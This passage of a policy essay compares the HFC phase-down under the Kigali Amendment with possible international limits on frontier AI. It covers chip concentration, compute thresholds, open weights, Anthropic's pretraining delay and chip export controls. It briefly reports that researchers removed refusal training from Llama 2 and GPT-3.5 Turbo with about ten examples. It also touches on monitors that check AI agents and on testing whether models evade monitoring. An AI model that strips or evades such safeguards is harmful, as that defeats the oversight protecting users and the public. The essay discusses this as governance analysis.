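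The Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), which represents equipment makers, said American companies were investing $5 billion through 2025 to take advantage of the amendment. It warned that the money might go to Europe and Asia if the United States stayed out. AHRI also credited the George W. Bush administration with first proposing a worldwide phase-down, in response to American investment in substitutes. The Congressional Research Service dates formal American involvement to at least 2009, the year Bush left office. AHRI had reason to stress the idea's Republican origins, because the treaty could not pass without Republican votes.

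The industry's economic case rested on *Economic Impacts of U.S. Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2018), by JMS Consulting and Inforum, a forecasting group at the University of Maryland. One senator later praised "a Maryland academic institution" for its contribution, in a speech recorded in the Congressional Record (2022). But AHRI and the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy had commissioned the study, as Kevin Fay of the Alliance told the EPA in an email (2018), in *Kigali Economic Analysis*. The Alliance is the renamed group that DuPont helped to found in 1980 to fight limits on CFCs. Fay, its director in 1986, was still working for it.

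The study projected that by 2027 the amendment would add 33,000 manufacturing jobs, raise exports by $5 billion and cut imports by nearly $7 billion, according to ES Magazine's *AHRI Releases Study Urging Adoption of Kigali Amendment*. The American share of the world market would rise from 7.2% to 9.0% with the amendment and fall to 6.2% without it. Gains are plausible for an industry with a lead in patents. Their size depends on how much American firms would have lost if the United States had stayed out, and the study's clients had an interest in a high figure.

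In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which covers the same 18 HFCs as the Kigali Amendment and requires the same 85% cut by 2036. Senators John Kennedy, a Republican, and Tom Carper, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, and industry and environmental groups both supported it. American companies now had to give up most HFCs whether or not the Senate approved the amendment, so some of the gains projected in 2018 no longer depended on ratification.

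The AIM Act also weakened the trade threat. Senator Robert Menendez told colleagues that without ratification American companies would be "locked out of export markets". But the coming trade ban covers HFCs, not HFOs or finished air conditioners, and the parties can exempt an outsider that meets the limits. The AIM Act would have put the United States in a good position to ask for an exemption. Some of the new coolants are blends that contain HFCs, though, and an exemption would have needed other governments' consent, so the risk was still real.

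American producers in 2020 had much the same commercial interest as DuPont in 1986. Both expected to sell a more expensive product that customers would not buy in volume while the old one remained cheap and legal. But DuPont's best substitutes were still years from sale, and by 2020 companies were already selling HFOs. DuPont also feared a rule that bound only American firms. By 2020 the EU and Japan were already cutting HFCs, so a domestic law would no longer impose costs on American companies alone.

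### The Senate vote of 2022

On 21 September 2022 the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27, five more than the required two-thirds of those present. Twenty-one Republicans voted for it, including their leader, Mitch McConnell (Friedman and Davenport, 2022, *Senate Ratifies Pact to Curb Broad Category of Potent Greenhouse Gases*). In 1997 the Senate had voted unanimously against any climate treaty that left developing countries without new commitments.

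That objection had not gone away. China has until 2045 to reach its final limit, nine years longer than the United States. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, organized a letter to senators that called the amendment a "consumer tax on air conditioning and refrigeration" and an unfair advantage for China. Just before the final vote, senators voted 96–0 to declare that China is not a developing country and to require the Secretary of State to propose removing it from the treaty's list of developing countries. This let senators object to China's terms without rejecting the treaty.

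Supporters used the rivalry with China as an argument for joining. Menendez said that China had "doubled down on yesterday's chemicals", and the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, predicted that American exports would rise "while China will lose out". Concern with relative gains usually makes agreement harder, but here it helped the treaty because senators expected the United States to gain more than China. China had accepted the amendment in 2021, so it evidently did not expect to lose much. Each side could believe it had done well, partly because China had obtained later deadlines and access to the Fund.

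The EPA now gives companies tradable yearly HFC allowances. The total fell to 60% of the baseline in 2024 and will fall to 30% in 2029. A separate 2023 EPA rule bans HFCs with the highest warming potential from particular products. Most foams, for instance, can't use blowing agents with a warming potential above 150. In the autumn of 2025 the EPA proposed easing some of this rule's limits and deadlines, including those for supermarkets. The agency can loosen its product rules, but only Congress can repeal the overall phase-down, because Congress wrote it into law.

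### Results so far

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Secretariat's October 2026 briefing. In developing countries they began falling in 2023, a year before those countries' freeze. According to a July draft of the briefing, *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), all but one industrial country had met their first targets, and almost all the developing countries due to freeze their use in 2024 had done so.

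Developing countries' use peaked in 2022, the last year that counted towards most of their baselines, so the early fall may or may not be the "significant achievement" the draft calls it. A country that had raised its use to get a higher baseline would have cut back in 2023 anyway. The figures for industrial countries are easier to interpret, since their limit dropped by a third in 2024.

Emissions will fall later than production, because HFCs leak for years from equipment already in use. The draft also projects that the world's cooling capacity will more than triple between 2022 and 2050, and that emissions from cooling, including those from the electricity it uses, could almost double by mid-century despite the amendment.

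Some regulators class the HFO replacements as PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds that they are restricting because many of them, or their breakdown products, last a very long time in the environment. The draft reports that this regulatory uncertainty already affects investment in fluorinated gases for foams and aerosols. Manufacturers can also use hydrocarbons, ammonia or carbon dioxide, which nobody can patent as chemicals, so the American patent holders may gain less than they hoped.

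### HFC-23 and the credits for destroying it

The amendment's clearest weakness concerns HFC-23, a gas that forms as waste when factories make HCFC-22. Its warming potential is 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide, the highest of the HFCs on the treaty's list. Since 2020 members have had to destroy it "to the extent practicable" and report each factory's emissions. Yet the atmosphere contains considerably more HFC-23 than the reported emissions account for.

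Trade bans do little to reduce HFC-23 emissions, because factories do not sell the gas. A plant that vents it saves the cost of running an incinerator and loses no customers. Phasing out HCFC-22 as a coolant will not eliminate this waste, because factories also use HCFC-22 to make non-stick plastics, and the treaty does not limit that use. The treaty also requires plants to destroy the gas only "to the extent practicable", so a government can argue that a leaking plant has complied. In the CFC-11 case, by contrast, once scientists had traced the new production, it was clearly illegal.

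The parties asked their experts for more information on HFC-23 in 2024 and, according to UNEP, again in 2025. The Ozone Secretariat reports that their November 2026 meeting encouraged but did not require governments to share emissions estimates based on air measurements, and asked for further scientific analysis. Relatively few factories make HCFC-22, so inspecting them should be much easier than searching for hidden foam workshops. The obstacle is more likely to be governments' reluctance to have their factories checked.

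An earlier scheme paid factories to destroy HFC-23, which rewarded them for producing it. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, a factory earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that it kept out of the air, and a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes. Suppose a plant made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and 300 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste. Destroying the waste earned 3.51 million credits, worth $35 million at $10 each, while the HCFC-22 brought in only $20 million at $2,000 a tonne. The plant had a reason to keep making HCFC-22 just to have waste to destroy, and no reason to redesign its process to produce less HFC-23. The scheme limited the damage by capping the output that could earn credits, and the EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

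The mistake was to pay for the value of the avoided warming, which was many times the cost of destroying the gas. The Multilateral Fund pays only the incremental cost, so a factory has little to gain from creating a problem for the Fund to solve. Under the Kigali text, the Fund also will not pay for any part of a country's costs that another scheme covers.

### Do benefits for members explain the difference?

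*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* offers a general explanation for why Kigali has worked better than Kyoto and Paris. It distinguishes two ways states can respond when one of them breaks a promise. Under "collective reciprocity", the others can only punish the offender by ceasing to cut emissions too, which harms everyone, including those who kept their word. This threat fails in Barrett's models. Under "club reciprocity", members withhold a benefit that only members enjoy, such as market access, so the punishment falls on the offender alone and the rest of the treaty survives. According to the paper, Kyoto and Paris rely on collective reciprocity, while Kigali has club reciprocity in the form of trade restrictions and the Fund.

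The paper tests this by comparing countries that had accepted strict limits with a synthetic control built from other countries. Dugoua used the same method on patents. The comparison also accounts for income and democracy, because rich democracies are more likely both to join such treaties and to cut emissions anyway.

| Treaty | Countries with strict limits | Estimated effect on yearly emissions, as a share of the 1990 level | Standard error |
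|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto (all greenhouse gases) | 34 | +0.9% | 8.7 |
| Paris (all greenhouse gases) | 40 | −1.4% | 3.5 |
| Kigali (HFCs only) | 40 | −11.7% | 3.3 |

The standard error is roughly how far chance alone could move an estimate. Only the Kigali effect is clearly larger than its standard error. Kyoto appeared to cut emissions by 25% of the 1990 level, but the effect disappeared when the analysis controlled for income and democracy.

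The result is good evidence that the countries with strict HFC limits cut their use, but weak evidence that benefits for members caused the cuts. The data end in 2022, and the treaty's trade restrictions start in 2033, although a note in the paper dates them to 2019. The Fund pays developing countries, and the 40 countries with strict limits were industrial. So neither benefit was reaching the countries whose emissions fell, but the prospect of the trade ban may have influenced them. Many of the 40 are EU members, and the EU had capped HFC sales under its own law since 2015. The comparison group included developing countries that could raise their future limits by using more HFCs in 2020–2022, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was.

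Another objection is that HFCs are a small and easy part of the climate problem. The author concedes that this may make them easier to cut. The Secretariat's figures imply that HFCs caused just under 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. Cooling equipment accounts for about nine-tenths of HFC emissions, and most uses had a substitute by 2016. Congress also treated HFCs differently from other climate measures. The Senate approved Kigali a month after passing Congress's main climate spending bill only on the vice-president's casting vote. Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* attributes the contrast to business interests, since the amendment leaves fossil fuels alone and so has "no downsides for businesses".

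HFCs were an equally small part of the problem under Kyoto, though, and their use kept growing. Kyoto let a country meet its single national limit by cutting other gases, so coolant makers had no deadline of their own. Kigali supports Barrett's 2008 proposal for a separate treaty on the industrial gases. But HFOs reached the market only after countries had agreed to Kyoto's limits, so better substitutes explain part of the difference, and the data cannot show how much.

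Some campaigners want to repeat the approach with methane, the second-largest cause of warming after carbon dioxide. Durwood Zaelke of the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, quoted in Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment* (2022), suggested the Montreal Protocol as the inspiration for a methane agreement. More than 100 countries have pledged to cut methane, but the pledge is not binding. Methane comes from cattle, rice fields, landfills, and oil and gas wells. A treaty with trade restrictions could probably start most easily with oil and gas, because companies trade them across borders in large quantities and can sell much of the methane they keep from leaking.

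## Frontier AI: who produces it, and what could replace it

Governments could limit HFCs because few factories made them and most users could buy substitutes. Frontier AI meets the first condition better than the second. A handful of companies train the most capable models, on chips that even fewer companies can make, although anyone who has a finished model's file can copy it. There is no obvious substitute that customers and armed forces would accept.

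### Developers and chipmakers

Five American companies train models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and France has Mistral. These ten companies are fewer than the thirteen chemical producers that shared the testing of CFC replacements. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on an index combining many tests, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States.

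Training a model takes compute, meaning processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15%. Greenhouse gas emissions are not concentrated in this way. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) points out that India, Russia and Brazil all contribute to climate change but seem unlikely ever to dominate AI.

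Even fewer companies can supply the chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, though Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres and Huawei designs chips in China. Nearly all the designers outside China pay one company, TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture their most advanced chips. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML in the Netherlands sells those machines, and each costs well over $100 million. Formosa Plastic could plan a CFC plant in 1989 because the technology was easy to obtain, but a company that wanted to compete with TSMC today would need many years and ASML's cooperation.

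Chips are still a weaker point of control than this suggests. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML earn more when AI companies buy more chips, and they have no substitute to sell, so a limit would put them in the same position as the methyl bromide makers. Chips also last for years, so those already in data centres would keep running if TSMC stopped production. By contrast, owners of leaky air conditioners soon ran short of coolant when CFC production stopped.

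### The gap between the United States and China

Published estimates of the American lead seem to contradict each other. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), found that the gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A month later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of American export controls on chips.

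Much of the disagreement comes from measuring the lead in different units. Epoch AI also compares the best models that anyone can download with the best that companies don't release for download. Since January 2026, the average gap between them has been 8 points on its index, or four months. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, so 8 points is about 5%. A lead of a few per cent can therefore be the same as a lead of several months. This conversion is rough because the other percentages come from different tests. A lead of four to nine months fits most of these figures. Anthropic's chief executive gave a slightly longer estimate in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead.

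In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think the size of the American lead matters less than what would happen to it if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into what China produces with its own chips, engineers and data, and what it gets from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on another's answers). If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, though by how much is uncertain. By contrast, a CFC maker in Taiwan would have needed nothing from DuPont to keep producing.

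### Why nobody can recall a released model

The leading Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) and run the model. Some American companies do the same with weaker models.

After a government closes a CFC plant, the CFCs the plant already made leak out of refrigerators and foam and slowly break down in the air. AI models don't decay. Copying one costs almost nothing, every copy is as good as the original, and the developer doesn't know who has one. By 2025 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than two million of them, and free programs let people run compressed versions on their own computers. If a developer removed a model from the site, copies people had already downloaded would still work.

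Users can also change the model they download. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Gomes cites researchers who undid this training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did so with both Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could adjust through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI can close that service or stop running the model, but Meta can't do either for copies of Llama 2 on other people's machines.

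An agreement among the ten developers could therefore stop the next model, but not the open-weight models already public, which are only about four months behind the best. A limit set below the best open-weight model would be unenforceable, and each new release raises the lowest limit that could be enforced. Closed models could also be copied if someone stole their weights.

Gomes opposes tight restrictions on open-weight models because countries without advanced chips cannot train their own. Without open models, these countries would depend on foreign companies or turn to sources nobody monitors. India raised a similar objection in 1990, when it feared depending on CFC substitutes it could not make.

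### More capability from less compute

Compute is easier to measure than most things about AI, so lawmakers use it to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

Figures published on 4 December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, weaken the case for such thresholds (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. Epoch AI's estimates for earlier models show that the savings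 in computation can be large.

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

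Moonshot built a far better model than GPT-4 with about a fifth of the compute. DeepSeek matched Grok 3 with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. Some of the Chinese developers' savings may come from distillation, which means training on the outputs of other models, in this case American ones that took more compute to train.

A hidden project could be relatively small. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage 40% of that in practice. At this rate, 25,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about four months. They would use some 35 megawatts of electricity, while companies are now building data centres of a gigawatt, nearly thirty times as much. Inspectors could miss 25,000 chips much more easily than a gigawatt site, but much less easily than a Chinese foam workshop.

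*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Anthropic's figure is bad for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller ones may now be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest may have taken more compute. Nesov also pointed out that better methods reduce the compute needed but do not eliminate it. If a model once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods become three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10²⁶.

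Small projects may also struggle to catch up because, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many new techniques help little in small training runs and more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small project that copied the leaders' methods would not get the same efficiency gains.

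These replies suggest that compute limits are still useful, but less so each year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that even a compute cap below what developers now use would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. The Montreal Protocol did not face this problem, because a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage no matter who makes it or how.

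### Does AI have a DuPont?

DuPont's change of side mattered because the company led its industry, expected regulation anyway and stood to gain from a rule that also bound its rivals. Anthropic is the obvious comparison. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

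One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, which quotes the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a pause that was only a cover.

Even a genuine delay of this kind achieves little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the length of the delay. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the postponement would be slightly longer than estimated.

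Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model to help build the next. If Anthropic kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60–90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5–5 months.

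The American aerosol ban of 1978 was a much larger sacrifice than Anthropic's delay, yet by 1987 rising CFC use in other countries and other products had cancelled most of the ban's benefit. Anthropic's delay binds only one company, which can end it at any time, whereas the ban was a law that bound every American producer.

Competitors can also take customers more easily in AI than they could in CFCs. CFCs were expensive to ship, so European producers could not easily take over DuPont's American buyers, whereas a business can switch from Claude to a rival's model in days. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is half of it. Anthropic may therefore lose a considerable amount for a small benefit to the world. DuPont faced the same mismatch and concluded that any further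 limit should be worldwide.

Amodei has drawn a similar one. His essay proposes American legislation covering every frontier developer, and an earlier essay proposed coordination with China. But he considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

It is less clear that Anthropic would profit from a limit on all developers. DuPont expected its substitutes to sell for far more than CFCs, but no AI company has a safer, more expensive product that customers would buy only if the law banned the current one. A freeze could still be profitable, because developers spend heavily on models that competitors overtake within months. If they all stopped at once, each could keep selling its current model without paying for the next. CFC makers stood to earn billions from scarcity in much the same way. But unless the developers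 of Chinese and open-weight models stopped too, they would offer an equal product for less within months, and the gain would disappear.

A cap on compute would come closest to giving Anthropic DuPont's advantage. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, believes the company trains models more efficiently than its rivals do, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. If he is right, a cap would reduce the capabilities of Anthropic's models less than those of its rivals' models.

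Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most, because it would bring in Claude models that the higher threshold misses. By contrast, DuPont supported the ozone treaty on the understanding that no provision would favour the Europeans. Anthropic does have one advantage under the laws it proposes, because it already meets some of their requirements. For example, it lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, so rivals that do not would have more to change.

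A limit on frontier models would also threaten more of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business, since models are nearly all they sell, whereas CFCs were only a small part of what DuPont sold. By that measure, Google and Meta could give up frontier models more easily, because they earn most of their money from advertising.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's strategy of trying to lead the field so that its safety practices spread. He argues that this pushes others to race as well, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". DuPont's lead in CFCs did not have this drawback, since a bigger CFC business did not make its rivals' products more dangerous.

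OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed common limits, which each company would pass only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Two of the leading developers are now asking for shared restraint, whereas no CFC producer did so until 1986. Some AI companies may be willing to support negotiations as DuPont did, but none has DuPont's commercial reason to want them to succeed.

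### Three possible substitutes

Specialised AI tools are the first candidate to replace frontier models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and other systems forecast the weather or examine medical scans. Each does one job, and none could run a company's software projects or plan its own successor. Buyers who need only that job already accept them, and a drug company may prefer AlphaFold to a general model. But many customers pay for frontier models because the same model can write code, answer letters and analyse accounts. Replacing it would take dozens of tools, and nobody has built one for every task.

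Armed forces use specialised systems to guide drones and recognise targets, so a limit on general models would not affect much of the AI they already have. They would still want general models to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Specialised tools can also be dangerous, since a program that designs useful proteins might help someone design a toxin. Replacing general models with specialised ones could therefore create a new problem for governments, as HFCs did when they replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but contributed to global warming.

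The second possible substitute is the models people already have. If governments banned only models above some level of capability, customers would lose future improvements but keep their present tools, which would probably continue to get cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford's finding that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. CFC substitutes, by contrast, cost several times as much as CFCs. For most commercial buyers, existing models are the best substitute available, provided their competitors face the same limit.

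That condition matters even more to armed forces, which judge a weapon against what the enemy has. A general would accept last year's model if the other side verifiably had nothing better, but not otherwise. Improving the substitute cannot remove the objection that the enemy may have something better.

Governments would also have to define the limit. Compute is a poor measure, for the reasons Anthropic's figures suggest. Pachocki proposed basing the common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and actions.

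In Kaplan's data, cited by Radar Digital, three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do with tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and track how much of the development work AI does.

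The third candidate is AI meant to be safer by design. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would form theories that account for the available data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be true. The system would have no goals of its own. Bengio suggested using it for scientific research and to check other AI systems, by estimating the chance that a planned action would do harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

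Researchers and doctors could use such a system for much of their work, since they often want a reliable answer and prefer to decide for themselves. It would not replace products that do the work, such as an AI agent that rewrites a company's software, because it would only give probabilities. But someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Armed forces might welcome honest estimates for intelligence analysis, but they also want systems that respond to a cyberattack or guide a drone faster than a person can.

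The other use Bengio proposes, as a check on agents, may sell better because a company could buy it in addition to the agent. It would reduce the danger of frontier AI without replacing it, much as better seals and recycling reduced CFC emissions before factories had new coolants. Bengio published the idea as a research plan, so at that point it was further from sale than HFC-134a was in 1987, when chemists already had the molecule but lacked an affordable way to make it.

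### What a limit would make companies invent

Dugoua found that research on CFC substitutes more than doubled after 1987, which suggests that a limit on AI might also produce the safety research that developers now lack. But the chemists knew which properties a new coolant needed, such as the right boiling point and little or no chlorine, and could test each candidate for them in a laboratory.

AI has no agreed list of this kind. Finke examined when governments could safely relax a limit on frontier AI and found no condition that is both accurate and easy to verify. A panel of experts could judge whether the danger had passed, but governments disagree about what the danger is. Some worry most about AI that escapes control, and others about weapons or unemployment. The panel could instead set precise research problems, such as proving that a system will never produce certain outputs, but solving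 them might not make AI safe. Finke adds that developers would work to satisfy whatever condition governments chose, whether or not doing so reduced the risk. American strawberry growers similarly worked to satisfy the "significant market disruption" test for methyl bromide.

Finke also examined eight treaties or groups of treaties on nuclear, biological and environmental dangers, including the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol. None included a condition for ending once it had succeeded. Finke recommends limiting frontier AI for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit.

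If governments promised to relax a limit once developers solved the safety problems behind it, developers would have a strong incentive to solve them, because they could then sell a better product. CFC makers had a weaker incentive, since substitutes could only replace the sales they were losing. But a promise to relax the limit works only if someone can recognise success. Outsiders can test whether a company's weights are hard to steal or whether its monitoring catches a misbehaving model, but they cannot yet test with confidence whether a model much more capable than today's would remain under control.

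The experts also disagree about how long the research would take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks many years of slowdown are needed.

The choice of limit also affects what companies invent. The cap on CFCs rewarded companies for finding substitutes, whereas a cap on compute would reward them for getting more capability from each operation, which would make the cap less effective. DeepSeek produced its R1 model while the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese developers as generally leaner and more efficient than American ones. The restrictions may not fully explain this efficiency, but they gave Chinese companies a reason to economise on compute. A limit tied to tested safety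 would reward research that makes models safer, if governments could agree on the tests.

### The dispute over the easy case

In a September 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Dlal called the Montreal Protocol one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. One reader objected that ozone was "an exceptionally easy problem" and a poor guide to climate change or AI, because the industry was concentrated in very few plants and substitution was very easy. Another replied that the protocol still took a joint decision. That reader added that only a handful of companies, all in one country, had frontier models, and that governments could fairly easily pause them for a while.

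The objection is right that there were few CFC makers and that they had an interest in a deal. The EPA also estimated that the cuts were well worth their cost to the United States. But substitution was harder than the objection implies. Refrigerator makers had no replacement ready in 1987, and most of the research came later. Concentration also doesn't explain why more than a hundred countries without a CFC industry joined, or why China and India did. Much of the reason was the trade bans and the Multilateral Fund, both of which governments had to design.

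The ozone problem was therefore easy to solve partly because of the treaty itself, which is a reason to learn from it. But negotiators in 1987 already had some advantages that are missing for AI. British scientists had reported the ozone hole two years earlier, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. Perlo quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun calling warnings of such a threat "complete B.S.", while Bengio takes them seriously. Perlo also notes that climate negotiations never involved national security rivalry like that now driving the AI race. Nor did the ozone negotiations, since no army depended on having better refrigerants than its enemies.

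The second reader has a good case that chip production is concentrated. ASML's position is stronger than DuPont's ever was, and two governments have jurisdiction over most of the world's AI computing power. The case is weaker for models. Chinese developers are several months behind and much of their work is already public, so if the American companies stopped, frontier models would soon no longer be "all in one country". A pause confined to the United States could last about as long as the American lead. A longer one would need China's agreement, or some way to keep China from overtaking.

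## Frontier AI: chip controls and payments to those outside

Since 2022 the American government has restricted chip sales to China to keep it from overtaking the United States in AI. Like the ozone treaty's trade bans, these controls deny outsiders something they can't easily make. But no agreement exists under which China could get the chips by accepting limits on AI.

### American chip controls since 2022

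In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, and a year later the department tightened the limits. The main aim of the controls, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is to stop rivals, particularly China, from buying or building such chips. The controls depend on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which make the chips or the equipment used to make them.

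US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times since 2025. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system under which data centres in most countries could have imported more chips by meeting security standards. In April the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to meet the American limits, and in May it withdrew the Biden system before it took effect. It let H20 sales resume three months after stopping them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The official in charge of export controls later pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports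 to China*. None of these decisions depended on how China regulates AI.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule would stop them from evading the controls this way. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre that does "significant" computing for companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

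The rule gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*). The Commerce Department issued it as Trump left for a meeting with President Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens China over technology before such meetings, and that the department faced reports that it had ignored chip smuggling.

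### China's proposed controls

On 16 October 2026 China published its own draft controls, which would add 40 AI, biomedicine and solar technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports. Of these 40, 23 concern AI (Xinhua, *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies*, 2026). The government proposes to ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26 (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*). The public could comment until 15 November, and exporters must register their transfers while the government finishes the list.

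China's proposed export bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Other large models would need a licence if they met any one of three tests, which an article in a Chinese magazine (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*) lists as training with at least 10²⁶ operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking among the world's ten most capable models.

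China's proposed controls would apply when a company sells its technology, licenses it for use abroad, comes under foreign ownership or installs an unpublished model on servers in another country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreign customers could still use Chinese models over the internet. The article traces the proposal partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus for $2–2.5 billion, and the Chinese government prohibited the sale in April 2026.

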